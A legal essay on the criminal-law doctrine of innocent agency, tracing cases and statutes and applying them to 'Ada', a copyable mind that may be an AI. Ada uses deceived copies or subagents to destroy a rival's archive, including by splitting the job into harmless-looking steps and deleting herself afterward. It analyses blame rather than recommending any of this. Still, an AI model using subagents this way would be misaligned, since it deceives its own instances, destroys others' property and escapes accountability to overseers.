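# Innocent agents and copies: who is to blame when a wrong is done through a copy of oneself

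## What is an innocent agent, and why might someone use a copy as one?

In criminal law, an innocent agent is someone who carries out the conduct of a crime without being guilty of it. *Participating in Crime* (2007), a report by the Law Commission, which proposes law reform for England and Wales, gives an example. A man hands a friend a package containing a bomb, says it is a birthday present, and asks the friend to take it to a third person. The friend delivers it, and the bomb kills the third person, as the man had hoped. The man is guilty of committing the murder himself, even though his friend delivered the bomb, and the friend is guilty of nothing.

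Innocent agents can include deceived friends, small children and people who are legally insane. A more unusual go-between would be a copy of the wrongdoer's own mind, or a second instance that an AI system starts to do part of its work. It could have the wrongdoer's character, skills and habits but not know the one fact that would make it guilty. Whether the old doctrine of innocent agency applies to it depends on the meaning of some legal terms and of "copy".

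### The parts of a crime and the people in it

Lawyers divide a crime into physical and mental parts. Australia's *Criminal Code Act 1995* calls these physical elements and fault elements, and under it the legislature may attach a different fault element to each physical element, or none. The fault element, traditionally called *mens rea*, is the state of mind that a crime requires, such as intention, knowledge or recklessness (roughly, going ahead while aware of a substantial risk). The Law Commission divides the physical side, the *actus reus*, into conduct, the circumstances in which it takes place, and its consequences. In the parcel case, the conduct is the delivery, the consequence is the death, and the fault is the intention to kill. The case is odd because the person who delivers the parcel is not the one who intends to kill.

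Murder is a result crime, meaning it is defined by an outcome. Anyone who causes a death with the required intention commits murder, almost regardless of the method. Burglary is a conduct crime because its definition requires a particular act, entering a building as a trespasser. It is easier to see how someone could cause a result through another person than how they could perform a particular act through one.

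The principal is the person who counts in law as committing the crime. Usually that is whoever physically carries it out, but it can also be someone who acts through an innocent agent. An accessory (American writers mostly say "accomplice") is a person who helps or encourages a crime that another commits. Suppose two people agree on a robbery, and one keeps watch while the other approaches the victim with a knife. The one with the knife is the principal and the lookout is an accessory. English courts convict both of robbery. Under the Accessories and Abettors Act 1861, anyone who aids, abets, counsels or procures an offence is liable to the same punishment as the principal.

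### Why an accessory normally needs a guilty principal

Lawyers call the lookout's liability derivative because the lookout is guilty of robbery only if somebody else commits the robbery. Helping is not a separate crime under this scheme. In one of the Law Commission's examples, a person prepares a syringe of heroin and hands it to someone else, who self-injects and dies. The supplier cannot be an accessory to the death, because injecting oneself was not an offence.

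The accessory's liability depends on the other person's guilt, not their conviction. The Australian Attorney-General's Department's *11.2 Complicity and common purpose*, part of a guide for practitioners, explains that prosecutors must prove that the other person committed the offence, but that the accessory can still go to prison if that person is never tried or is acquitted.

Capps (2024) criticises the arrangement in *Rethinking Accomplice Liability*, arguing that nobody should answer for another person's act and that courts should judge each helper by what the helper did and thought. The Law Commission took a partly similar view in 1993, when it proposed to abolish accessory liability on the ground that a helper's fault is complete as soon as the help is given, whatever the other person does next. It later dropped the proposal, partly because a conviction for mere "assisting" would understate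 what some helpers have done.

Capps traces the conventional defence of the rule to an influential 1985 article by the legal scholar Sanford Kadish. On this view, if one person's act leads to a harm through another person's voluntary act, the first person has not committed the crime of causing that harm. The robber chose to rob, and the lookout only made it easier, so the lookout can be held responsible for the robbery only through the robber's guilt.

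This leaves a hole when the person who acted is guilty of nothing. The Law Commission describes several ways that can come about. The person may be incapable of crime altogether, being legally insane or under ten, the age of criminal responsibility in England and Wales. The person may lack the fault element, like the friend with the parcel. Or the person may have a complete defence such as duress, which excuses most crimes committed under threat of death or serious injury. The Commission's examples are uncomfortable ones:

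- An adult gives a loaded gun to a nine-year-old, knowing that the child wants to hurt someone seriously, and the child shoots.
- A liar gets an acquaintance to fetch something from a house by pretending that the owner has agreed.
- A man tells someone to steal, and threatens to cut off the fingers of that person's child if they refuse.

If the derivative theory is applied strictly, a court could not convict the adult, the liar or the man making threats of the shooting, the burglary or the theft, because there was no principal offence for their guilt to derive from. When the Commission wrote, the liar and the man making threats would still have been guilty of incitement, a separate offence of encouraging crime. The adult who handed over the gun would not have been, because handing over a weapon is assistance rather than encouragement.

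Courts have filled this gap mainly by treating the person behind the innocent agent as the principal. Williams (1992), in *Innocent Agency and Causation*, distinguishes this from accessory liability, since the instigator perpetrates a real crime and the agent commits none. An American textbook chapter, *§ 30.03 Accomplice Liability*, gives the example of a man who trains his dog to bring him the neighbour's newspaper every morning, and keeps the paper. The man is liable for theft as the principal, not as the dog's accomplice. The textbook applies the same reasoning to a man who falsely tells an acquaintance that he owns the mower on the neighbour's lawn, so that the acquaintance goes to retrieve it for him.

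"Innocent" has a narrow meaning here. In *Seifert v. State* (1903), an Indiana court held that the test is whether the agent is criminally responsible for the particular crime charged, and that moral innocence does not decide the question. A go-between can therefore behave badly and still be an innocent agent for that crime.

Someone might use an innocent agent to escape blame. In *State v. Hunkins* (1895), a Wisconsin court dealt with a fraudulent sale in which the person who signed the deed knew nothing of the fraud. The court observed that if the signer's innocence cleared everybody, evading the statute would be "ridiculously easy", because a dishonest seller would only have to put the property in an honest person's name and have that person sign. This can be called laundering responsibility, which means arranging a wrong so that nobody, or somebody less to blame, has to answer for it.

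### Copies, forks and subagents

A copy, or fork, is a second mind that starts with the character and memories of an existing one, the original, though someone may have removed some of the memories. Once the copy exists, the two can learn different things and make different choices, and neither knows what the other is thinking unless they communicate.

Nobody can copy a human mind, so any claim about a human copy's guilt is about an imagined case. AI systems, however, already routinely start further instances of themselves.

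Current AI agents are language models (programs trained to produce text) with tools that let them read files, run commands or edit documents. The model draws on what it learned in training and on its context, which consists of its instructions, the conversation so far and the contents of whatever it has opened. Two instances of the same model with different contexts have the same dispositions but different knowledge. When an agent divides up a task and starts another instance to do part of it, the first agent is called the orchestrator and the new instance is called a subagent.

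Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, part of the documentation for its programming tool Claude Code, describes two forms of this. An ordinary subagent does not see the conversation or the files that the main agent has read. It works from the main agent's summary of the task, its own standing instructions and, in most cases, some general notes about the project. The other form, called a fork, inherits the entire conversation up to the moment of the split, with the same model, instructions and tools. In both forms, only the result returns to the main conversation. According to the July 2026 documentation, subagents can start their own subagents, up to five levels deep, but a fork cannot start another fork.

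These are copies to different degrees. The user can set a subagent to run on a different, cheaper model, which makes it more like a junior colleague than a duplicate. A fork is much closer to a full copy, since it starts with everything the main agent has. An ordinary subagent on the same model falls in between, because it has the same trained dispositions but almost none of the recent history.

A copy or subagent has partial context when it has only some of the facts its maker has. In AI systems there is usually nothing sinister about this. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* compares subagents to browser tabs, where one can follow up a side matter without losing the main thread. Anyone who delegates leaves things out, and an orchestrator that passed on everything would lose much of the benefit of delegating. But the same arrangement would serve a bad purpose equally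 well. For example, a subagent told to delete a folder cannot see the conversation in which the orchestrator learned whose folder it was.

A copy also has advantages over a stranger for someone who wants an innocent agent. It has the original's skills, and the original has a good idea of which story it will believe, because the original would have believed the same one. A stranger usually has to be lied to, while with a copy it may be enough to remove a memory or leave a sentence out of the instructions. The drawback is that a copy knows the original's grudges first-hand and may guess what the errand is for.

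### Ada and the archive

Ada is a mind that can be copied. She could be an AI system or a human being in some imagined future. She wants to destroy an archive that belongs to a rival. In this example, destroying it without the rival's consent is a crime that requires intention or recklessness. If Ada erased the archive herself, she would clearly be guilty. The example has five versions, and in each she works through a copy instead.

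1. Ada tells the copy that the archive is obsolete and due for disposal. The copy believes her and erases it.
2. The copy knows everything: whose archive it is, that the rival wants to keep it, and why Ada wants it gone. It erases the archive anyway.
3. Ada tells the copy that the archive is obsolete, but the copy suspects otherwise. Perhaps it notices that someone edited the files last week, or it remembers how Ada feels about the rival. It goes ahead without asking.
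4. Ada makes several copies and gives each one a harmless-looking step. One lists where the backups are, another shortens the period for which the system keeps them, another marks the main files as expired, and the last runs the regular clean-up. None of them sees the whole.
5. Ada sends the copy, and then her own deletion follows. By the time anyone discovers the loss, the copy exists and Ada does not.

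If the copy were a human stranger, some of these cases would be familiar. Version 1 would be the parcel case again, where one person performs the act and another is at fault. Version 2 would be an ordinary crime by two people, with the stranger who erases the archive as the principal and Ada, who asked for it, as an accessory. But the copy has Ada's character and remembers her life as its own, and the legal roles assume at least two people with separate minds and pasts. It is not obvious that Ada and her copy count as two people for this purpose, or that it matters if they don't.

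The time of copying complicates cases where the copy doesn't know about the plan. Ada may make the copy before she thinks of destroying the archive, so that the plan was never part of the copy's past. Or she may form the plan, make the copy, and then remove its memory of the plan. This second copy comes from a mind that had already decided to commit the crime, and has lost only the memory of deciding. When erasing the archive, the two copies could have exactly the same beliefs and intentions and differ only in their history.

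In every version, the question is whether Ada is less to blame than if she had erased the archive herself and, if so, whether the copy bears the rest of the blame or nobody does.

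## How does criminal law convict a person who acted only through someone else?

In version 1 of Ada's case, the copy believes a lie and unknowingly does the damage. English courts have dealt with similar cases involving humans since the sixteenth century, and most of the early ones were poisonings.

### The founding cases

*The Doctrine of Innocent Agency* (Alldridge, 1990) discusses *Saunders and Archer* (1575), in which Saunders gave his wife an apple he had poisoned. She ate a little and gave the rest to their child, who died. Saunders was guilty of murder even though his wife had fed the child, and a later textbook describes her as his innocent agent.

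Lanham's *Accomplices, Principals and Causation* describes *Vaux's Case* (1591), in which Vaux gave the victim poison and said it was a fertility drug. The victim drank it while Vaux was elsewhere, and died. Vaux was guilty of murder. There was no go-between, so the innocent agent, if there was one, was the victim.

In an anonymous case of 1665, a woman killed her estranged husband by giving one of their daughters a poisonous powder, supposedly for his cold, which another daughter then gave to him. The court convicted the wife as principal and found the daughters "in no fault" because neither knew about the poison.

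In *Michael* (1840), a mother had boarded her baby with a nurse and wanted the baby dead. She gave the nurse laudanum, a preparation of opium, and said it was medicine. The nurse thought the baby didn't need any and put it away. The nurse's five-year-old son later found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The court convicted the mother of murder, even though she had chosen the nurse to give the laudanum and had never asked the boy to do anything.

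In *Butt* (1884), the defendant gave his employer's bookkeeper false information, intending it to go into the books, and the bookkeeper entered it in good faith. The court convicted Butt, as principal, of falsifying accounts. The bookkeeper resembles Ada's copy more closely than anyone in the poisoning cases does, because he was a competent adult doing a routine job and relying on what a colleague had told him.

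Alldridge finds that in the early English cases the agent was innocent because of ignorance or infancy. Insanity became a third ground mainly through the textbooks. The one old case cited for this, *Tyler and Price* (1838), involved an insane man who gathered a mob and killed a constable while leading it. The court convicted his followers as principals. Alldridge thinks the case has nothing to do with innocent agency, because it makes little sense to call a madman the agent of the mob he was leading.

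The word "agent" can mislead, because in private law it means someone with authority to make contracts or other legal arrangements on another person's behalf. Saunders's wife had no such authority, and the boy in *Michael* had no arrangement with anyone. For this reason, two High Court of Australia judges in *Pinkstone v The Queen* (2004) preferred the term "innocent instrument".

### Why the courts made the sender a principal

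The poisoning cases had no guilty principal, so the person who supplied the poison could not be an accessory. Lanham thinks the court in *Vaux's Case* was tempted to treat Vaux as an accessory but gave up the idea for this reason.

Procedure made things worse, because for a long time prosecutors could not charge an accessory until a court had convicted the principal. Alldridge dates the final abolition of this rule to 1826, though Lanham describes a judge still applying it in *Leddington* (1839). The accused was charged with inciting a woman to kill herself with arsenic. Suicide was a felony, which made the dead woman the principal. No court could convict her, so the judge directed the jury to acquit. Vaux, who had lied about what was in the cup, was a murderer, while a man accused of persuading someone to take what she knew was poison went free. Parliament later made abetting suicide a separate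 offence.

So the judges in the poisoning cases could either convict the sender as the murderer or convict nobody, and they openly gave this as their reason. In *Pinkstone*, Justice Kirby quotes a judge who told a jury in 1633 that if the sender were not convicted, "a man should be murdered and there should be no principal". A legal writer in 1762 called the doctrine "a rule of necessity".

This history makes Alldridge suspicious of the doctrine. He thinks it was a way around the law of accessories, and that prosecutors still use it as a last resort. He would base an accessory's guilt on a wrongful act even where no court could convict the person who did it. Williams disputed this proposal, and Alldridge (1992) defended it in *Common Sense Innocent Agency and Causation*. Both writers would find the poisoners guilty but disagree about what to call them, which matters mostly for crimes that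 are harder to commit through another person.

### The police as innocent agents

An odd modern example is the Virginia Supreme Court's *Bailey v. Com* (1985). Joseph Bailey and Gordon Murdock lived about two miles apart near Roanoke and had a history of abusing each other over citizens' band radio. Bailey knew that Murdock had poor eyesight, owned a handgun and became furious if anyone insulted General Patton. One evening in May 1983, when both men were drunk, Bailey insulted Patton and repeatedly told Murdock to take his gun and wait on the front porch, saying he was coming over to injure or kill him.

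Bailey then called the police anonymously and reported a man on a porch waving a gun. Officers drove past and saw nothing. Bailey went back to the radio, scolded Murdock for not being outside and said he would be there in a minute. He called the police again and said that Murdock was threatening to shoot anything that moved.

Three officers went to the house. Murdock came out with the gun and sat down on the top step. When an officer told him to leave the gun and walk away, Murdock cursed him, picked it up and opened fire. The officers shot back and fatally wounded him. Before he died, he said several times that he hadn't known they were the police.

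A jury convicted Bailey of involuntary manslaughter, and he received six months in jail and a fine of $1,000. On appeal he conceded that a jury could find his conduct grossly negligent, with a callous disregard for human life. But he argued that he hadn't killed Murdock, because he had been at home two miles away and only the people who fired could be principals. The court rejected this argument. It held that someone who "effects a criminal act through an innocent or unwitting agent" is a principal, and that Bailey had used the police to harm Murdock. It made no difference that he and the officers had no common goal.

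Bailey's case extends the doctrine of innocent agency in two ways. The officers were armed professionals who made their own decisions, unlike a five-year-old with a bottle. And the crime was one of extreme carelessness, so the prosecution did not have to prove that Bailey wanted Murdock dead. By contrast, under the definition in a 1972 Law Commission working paper, the sender "intentionally causes" the physical elements of the offence. Bailey certainly intended a confrontation. It is less clear whether he intended a shooting, and under the Virginia rule the jury didn't have to decide.

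### Five modern rules

Legislatures have since put the idea into statutes. American federal law and the Australian and German criminal codes each contain a version. So do the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a model for the states, and the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court to try genocide, war crimes and similar offences.

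| Rule | Central words | Does the wording require an innocent go-between? |
|---|---|---|
| Model Penal Code, section 2.06(2)(a) | "causes an innocent or irresponsible person to engage in such conduct" | Yes |
| United States Code, title 18, section 2(b) | "willfully causes an act to be done" | No |
| Australian Criminal Code, section 11.3 | "procures conduct of another person" | No |
| German Criminal Code, section 25(1) | commits the offence "through another" | No |
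| Rome Statute, Article 25(3)(a) | "through another person, regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible" | No, and it rules the requirement out |

Only the Model Penal Code makes the go-between's innocence part of the rule. The Australian section is headed "Innocent agency", but *Innocent agency*, from the Attorney-General's Department's guide for practitioners, explains that the heading is there for convenience. Australian prosecutors do not have to prove that the go-between was innocent, which is useful when nobody can tell whether the courier was in on the plan.

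The common law is stricter on this point. Justices McHugh and Gummow wrote in *Pinkstone* that the doctrine depends on the go-between being innocent. A go-between with a guilty mind may be the perpetrator, and the sender an accessory. The sender is usually guilty of the same crime either way, but on a different basis.

The rules also describe the link between sender and go-between in different words. The American rules refer to causing and the Australian one to procuring, which the Attorney-General's Department takes to mean intentionally bringing something about. In its guide's example, a passenger who keeps handing the driver drinks has helped with the offence of drunk driving, while one who spikes the driver's drink without the driver realising has procured it. The passenger and driver don't need to have agreed on anything.

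A smaller difference concerns the sender's own legal position. The Australian section requires that the conduct would have been an offence if the sender had engaged in it, while the American federal one requires only that it would have been an offence if done "by him or another". Suppose an outsider uses threats to make a government official abuse public office, a crime that only officials can commit. According to the Australian guide, the outsider is not guilty under section 11.3, because an essential element is missing. The words "or another" in the American rule seem to have been written to cover such defendants.

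The Australian section also applies when the sender and the agent each carry out part of the crime. In one of the guide's examples, a man posts a fraudulent order for goods and sends someone who knows nothing about the fraud to collect them. The man does the deceiving and the other person obtains the goods, so neither does everything that the offence of obtaining by deception requires. The man is still guilty of it because the law combines their acts.

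### Why an informed choice makes the difference

None of these texts explains why so much should depend on what the go-between knows. The best-known explanation is Kadish's point about voluntary acts, which *Accomplice Liability* (Capps, 2020) illustrates with a stolen wallet. If Peter programs a drone to take Violet's wallet, he commits theft, since the drone is only his instrument. If Alice pays Peter to take it while she distracts Violet, Peter's voluntary act stops the law from tracing the theft back to her, so she can be guilty only as his accessory.

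For this to work, "voluntary" has to mean more than "deliberate". The friend who carries the parcel bomb walks to the door deliberately, but he believes he is delivering a birthday present, so he has not chosen to deliver a bomb. Since nobody between the sender and the death makes a free and informed decision to kill, the law traces the death back to the sender, as it would if a drone had carried the parcel. A small child or a legally insane person cannot make such a decision. Someone acting under a death threat can decide to kill, but not freely.

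This also makes sense of *Michael*. It is easier to say that the mother started the events that led to a death than that she used the nurse's son, since she never asked him for anything. Nobody who understood what was in the bottle made a decision between her act and the death.

Being able to predict the other person's choice doesn't change the result. In an example from the philosopher Blomberg, Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He tells Omar, truthfully, that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved, knowing there is a 0.8 probability that Omar will then kill Mouzone. Omar thinks it over, decides freely and kills him. Blomberg writes that Stringer would escape liability in every legal system he knows of. Stringer wanted the death as much as Vaux did and foresaw it about as well, but Omar knew what he was doing. Similarly, Ada can probably predict her copy better than anyone else, but on Kadish's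 account that would not make her the principal if the copy knew all the facts and chose to go ahead.

Kadish himself had doubts about this. *Reckless Complicity* (Kadish 1997) traces the law's attitude partly to an ethic of individualism, which holds that people are, with limited exceptions, not responsible for what others do. Kadish calls this ethic deeply ingrained and "normatively problematic". Capps is more hostile. He points to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who accused President Truman of committing massacres at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Many people objected to the word "massacres", but as far as Capps knows, nobody seriously argued that the pilots had committed them and Truman had not.

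The objection is good, but it concerns go-betweens who know what they are doing. If Capps is right, Alice is as much a thief as Peter. The objection doesn't affect the case of the man with the parcel bomb, whom Kadish and Capps would both count as a murderer.

Lanham argues instead that an instigator becomes a principal once their contribution is dominant enough, whether or not the other person counts as an innocent agent. One of his examples is a 1934 Arkansas case in which bank robbers forced a teller to come along as a human shield. A town marshal accidentally killed the teller while shooting at the robbers, and the court held a robber guilty of murder. It would be strange to call the marshal the robber's agent, because he was the robber's opponent. Lanham also considers someone who forces a witness to give false evidence in a capital trial, so that an innocent defendant is executed. If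 the witness is guilty of nothing, the instigator has caused the death through a series of innocent agents: the witness, the judge, the jury and the executioner.

The difference between informed and uninformed agents also matters when police officers complete a delivery of drugs. Pinkstone, the defendant in the Australian case, sent a box of methylamphetamine by air from Sydney to Perth, where police officers in borrowed airline uniforms handed it to the man who came to collect it. The airline staff who flew and unloaded the box knew nothing about the drugs, and everyone accepted that they were Pinkstone's innocent agents. But Justices McHugh and Gummow held that handing over the box could not count as Pinkstone's act, because a police officer had done it.

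The shots fired by the police in Roanoke therefore counted as Bailey's act, but the handover in Perth did not count as Pinkstone's. The officers' knowledge explains the difference. Their aims don't, because both groups were doing police work. The Roanoke officers had no idea that Bailey had arranged the scene, whereas the Perth officers believed that the box contained drugs and let it through to catch the people involved.

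The law is unsettled when the agent knows about the plan and only pretends to go along with it. In *Collins* (1983), on which *Bailey* relied, the Virginia Supreme Court treated an undercover policewoman as an innocent agent when she collected fees for a man charged with pandering. An English court had reached the opposite result in *Johnson* (1841). A servant pretended to go along with a would-be burglar, told the police and opened the doors on their instructions, and the court held that the man was not guilty of burglary.

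### A test, and Ada's first case

The cases and statutes can be reduced to five conditions, most of which are common to all the systems above. The notes list the exceptions and apply each condition to version 1, in which Ada lies to the copy about the archive and the crime requires intention or recklessness.

1. **The agent's conduct, alone or together with the sender's, supplies all the physical elements of the crime.** The copy erases the archive, and the rival has not consented. Ada's own part was only to tell a lie, but she doesn't need to have done more.

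2. **The agent is not guilty of that crime.** The copy thinks it is clearing out rubbish. It does not intend to destroy anything the rival wants, and since it believes Ada, it is not aware of a risk that it might. A copy with suspicions would be harder to classify. The common law and the Model Penal Code insist on this condition, and the other four texts would let a prosecutor skip it. There is also some doubt about which excuses count. The Australian guide includes agents who act under threats, while Alldridge notes that none of the judges adopted that view when counsel put it to the House of Lords in *Howe* (1987).

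3. **The sender brought the agent's conduct about, and no free and informed act by anyone else came in between.** The copy erases the archive because of what Ada told it. Nobody who knew the truth had a hand in it. If a technician had discovered the lie and let the deletion run for reasons of his own, Ada would have an argument like Pinkstone's.

4. **The sender has the fault element that the crime requires.** Ada knows whose archive it is and wants it gone. She satisfies even the strict version of this condition, in which the sender must intend the physical elements to happen. On the Virginia approach, it would have been enough if she had sent the copy off without caring whether the archive was still in use.

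5. **The sender would have been guilty if they had done the same thing personally, and the crime is one that a person can commit through another.** Ada would clearly have been guilty if she had erased the files herself. Destroying an archive is a matter of producing a result, so the crimes that resist the doctrine do not cause trouble here. The American federal rule is looser about the first half of this condition.

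Ada meets all five, so she is guilty as a principal of the same crime as if she had never made a copy. The test does not depend on how much the copy resembles her. Several of the texts require the defendant to act through "another person", but arguing that a copy is not one would hardly help Ada. If the copy is not a person, it is presumably a tool, like Peter's drone, and a person who uses a tool can be convicted without any special doctrine.

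### Timing and withdrawal

The test does not specify when the sender must have the fault element. Alldridge opens his article with Fagin, the gang leader in *Oliver Twist*, who sends out boys below the age of criminal responsibility to steal handkerchiefs. Theft requires the thief to intend, at the moment of the taking, to deprive the owner, but Fagin might be asleep at that moment.

A Virginia appeal court decided a real case like this in 2004, *Victor Ray McAlevy v. Commonwealth of Virginia* (FindLaw). McAlevy sold a relative's farming equipment to a man named Swain, who believed that McAlevy had the right to sell it. When Swain wanted to collect it, McAlevy said that he had to be in Roanoke and told him to go ahead, so Swain collected it alone. The court said that a thief must intend to steal when the goods are carried away, and it attributed Swain's carrying away to McAlevy. It didn't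 ask what McAlevy was thinking while Swain loaded the equipment. It held that the case was legally the same as if McAlevy had removed the equipment first and then sold it.

There are two ways to justify that result. One is to look for fault at the time of the sender's own act. The Model Penal Code supports this approach by referring to a person who causes the conduct while "acting with" the necessary culpability. The phrase "willfully causes" in the federal rule supports it too. Fagin was awake when he sent the boys out, just as a bomber is awake when setting a time bomb, and no one would acquit the bomber for being asleep when it went off.

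The other approach is to treat the agent's act as the sender's own, done when the agent does it. In *Brisac and Scott* (1803), an English court took this view of two conspirators whose false vouchers had reached the navy's officials through people who knew nothing about the fraud. On this approach, the sender needs the fault element at that later moment. Fagin still has it, because an intention continues even when the person isn't thinking about it, just as someone who plans to catch a morning train still intends to catch it while asleep the night before.

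The two approaches can give different results when the sender's state of mind changes between the sending and the act. Say Ada honestly believes that the archive is obsolete when she sends the copy. An hour later, before the copy erases it, she learns that it isn't obsolete, but she is delighted and says nothing. If she must have the fault element when she sends the copy, she caused the erasure innocently and is guilty only if the law gives her a duty to call the copy back. If the erasure counts as her act when it happens, she has the fault element in time. Section 11.3 does not settle which approach applies, because it requires both the fault element and the procuring but does not expressly require them to coincide.

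The reverse case, in which a guilty sender has second thoughts, came before the High Court of Australia in *White v Ridley* (1978). *Pinkstone* sets out the facts. White sent a box with cannabis hidden in it from Singapore to Australia by an air carrier that knew nothing about the drug. After arriving in Australia himself, he began to suspect he was under surveillance and tried to stop the shipment. The carrier still brought the box in, and a court convicted him of importing a prohibited drug. A divided High Court upheld the conviction. The majority's decision depended on whether White had done all that was reasonably necessary to stop the importation.

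Under this demanding standard, a change of heart or a half-hearted attempt to cancel is not enough to escape liability. But the majority's approach seems to allow that a sender who did everything reasonable to cancel might escape it, even if the goods arrived anyway. This is hard to reconcile with a simple comparison to the time bomb, since a bomber who tries hard to defuse the bomb and fails has still killed someone.

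How long the sender has to withdraw depends on how the law defines the crime. White's offence was importing, which was not complete until the box reached Australia. Pinkstone's was supplying, which the statute defined to include sending, so the judges who upheld his conviction did not need to treat the final handover as his act. Two of them said that a person commits the offence as soon as they knowingly put the drug into a delivery system, intending someone to receive it, which leaves almost no time to withdraw.

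Ada's crime is complete only when the archive is destroyed, so she can withdraw until then. If she has a direct line to the copy, she may be better placed to withdraw than White, who had to rely on an airline's cargo office. That would make it harder for her to claim that one unanswered message was all she could reasonably do. The surest way to withdraw would be to tell the copy the truth. If the copy then stopped, the archive would survive. If it went ahead anyway, it would be acting freely and with full information, so on Kadish's account the crime would be the copy's own, and Ada would be at most an accessory.

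## How much can the agent know before it stops being innocent?

The copy in version 1 knows nothing about Ada's plan, and the copy in version 2 knows all of it. Some agents fall in between. They may suspect something, know that they are doing wrong but not how much, or know exactly what they are doing but be too frightened to stop.

An agent can know nearly all the physical facts and still be innocent. Alldridge describes *Else* (1964), in which Kemp conducted a sham Church of England wedding. The groom, Else, had arranged it to deceive the bride's mother. Kemp knew that he wasn't ordained, but he believed he was taking part in a charade. The court held that he was no more pretending to be in holy orders than an actor would have been, and it quashed his conviction. Prosecutors had charged Else only with helping Kemp, and the court assumed that neither conviction could stand without the other.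 If Else had duped Kemp, as Alldridge thinks he might have, then Else escaped conviction because the man he deceived was innocent.

### Suspecting and not asking

A person is wilfully blind to a fact if they think it is probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it, usually so that they can later deny having known. English and American courts treat this as equivalent to knowledge. In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a man drove a car from Mexico into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. He admitted noticing the compartment but said he hadn't known what was in it. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction for knowingly bringing in the drug, because a jury could find that he had deliberately avoided finding out.

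The US Supreme Court defined wilful blindness more exactly in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). A Hong Kong company had bought a competitor's deep fryer and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then asked a lawyer to check whether its design infringed any patents, without telling him that the design was a copy. He found no problem. The Court held that the company had been wilfully blind to the competitor's patent. Under its test, a person is wilfully blind to a fact if they believe it is highly probable and deliberately act to avoid learning it. This was a civil case, but the Court took the test from criminal law.

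The lawyer resembles a subagent with partial context. He was competent and did what the company asked, but the company hadn't told him the one fact that mattered. His ignorance didn't help the company, because the company had arranged it.

Recklessness is easier to prove than wilful blindness because it doesn't require proof that someone tried to avoid the truth. A copy that has doubts about the archive and goes ahead without asking may not have taken any "deliberate action" to stay ignorant, but it is probably reckless, especially if one message to the rival would have settled the matter. Wilful blindness would matter more if the crime required knowledge.

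When an agent half-suspects the truth, whether the agent is guilty is a separate question from whether its choice was informed enough for the law to stop tracing the harm back to the sender. The answers usually match, but a wilfully blind agent may be guilty without being fully informed. The law treats such agents as if they knew, so that they can't benefit from avoiding the truth. It would be strange if the sender, who told the lie, could benefit from this treatment.

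### An agent guilty of something less

A semi-innocent agent is someone guilty of a lesser crime than the person who set them to act. The standard English example was *Richards* (1973). Mrs Richards hired two men to beat her husband badly enough to put him in hospital for a month, but they hurt him less than she had wanted. The men were guilty of malicious wounding, while the trial court convicted her of procuring a graver offence, wounding with intent to cause grievous bodily harm. The Court of Appeal reduced her conviction to match theirs. It left her sentence unchanged, which Alldridge calls "typical, unprincipled English pragmatism".

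Most British academics disliked the decision, though Kadish defended it. Glanville Williams thought it unreasonable that an instigator should be protected if the agent was partly guilty but not if the agent was completely innocent. Alldridge sympathises with the aim but objects that nobody had committed the more serious offence, so Mrs Richards could not have procured it. He thinks a court can't make a crime by adding one person's intention to another person's act.

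The House of Lords overruled *Richards* in *Howe* (1987). In one of the appeals, Burke had shot a man, allegedly at the instigation of his co-defendant Clarkson, but said that the gun had gone off by accident. The trial judge had told the jury that if they convicted Burke only of manslaughter, they could not convict Clarkson of murder. The Lords held instead that an instigator who intended the death can still be guilty of murder when the killer's crime is reduced to manslaughter for a reason special to the killer.

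Alldridge would also convict Clarkson, but for a different reason. If Burke really fired by accident, no one committed a murder to which Clarkson could be an accessory. But Clarkson, intending a death, sent an armed man after the victim, and the victim died without anyone else choosing to kill. On this view, Clarkson committed the murder himself, as the poisoners did.

Ada could easily create a semi-innocent agent. She could admit that the archive belongs to her rival but falsely tell the copy that she has a backup and will restore everything in the morning. The copy would then think it was playing an unkind trick. It may be guilty of a minor offence, such as interfering with someone else's files, but under *Howe* Ada could still be guilty of a more serious one.

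### Acting under a threat

An agent under duress may know every relevant fact. In *Bourne* (1952), a man forced his wife to have sex with a dog, and a court convicted him of aiding and abetting her offence. He argued on appeal that she would have had a defence of duress, so there was no offence for him to aid, but the court rejected this argument. The result fits Alldridge's proposal better than the usual rule about accessories, because the act was still wrong and only the wife had an excuse.

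*Howe* also decided that duress is never a defence to murder in English law. A man who steals because someone has credibly threatened to kill him is not guilty of theft, but if he kills because of the same threat, he is guilty of murder and the person who threatened him is an accessory. He may be just as frightened and know just as much in both cases. No court has had to rule on whether a threat to delete a copy would count as a threat of death.

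In *Helping, Doing, and the Grammar of Complicity*, Yeager (1996) applies one principle to threats and lies. A person who gets someone else to do something has done it himself if he knowingly exploits or creates that person's lack of independence. A father who gets his small son to paint the house has therefore painted it, but someone who hires a decorator has not. The sender of a parcel can create this lack of independence by threatening the carrier or lying about what is inside. If he neither exploits nor creates it, he has only helped or asked.

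Yeager concludes from this that nobody can use another person by accident. On this view, if a man lends a gun to someone he doesn't realise is insane, the shooting that follows is not the lender's act. This conflicts with what Yeager calls the generally accepted view, that a sender who wrongly thinks the agent understands the situation is still a principal.

A copying error could produce such a case. Suppose Ada means to send an accomplice who knows everything, but the process drops the relevant memories, and the copy erases the archive believing it is doing routine maintenance. Ada never meant to use an innocent agent, so Yeager would probably say that she has not acted through the copy. For a crime defined by its result, the generally accepted view seems better. Ada sent the copy to destroy the archive, the copy destroyed it, and only Ada made an informed choice to have it destroyed.

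### The informed volunteer

The agent who knows the facts and acts freely is at the top of the scale. The leading English case is *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007). *Manslaughter; Causation* (2008), a note in *The Journal of Criminal Law*, describes the facts. A man asked Kennedy for something to make him sleep. Kennedy warned him to take care not to go to sleep permanently, prepared a syringe of heroin and gave it to him. The man injected himself, returned the empty syringe and died.

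The House of Lords quashed Kennedy's conviction for manslaughter. Asked when a supplier is guilty of manslaughter if the other person freely takes the drug and dies, it answered, "In the case of a fully informed and responsible adult, never." The volunteer's act breaks the causal chain if it is free, deliberate and informed. Kennedy couldn't be an accessory either, as in the Law Commission's syringe example. If the volunteer's act is a crime against somebody else, the sender is normally an accessory at most.

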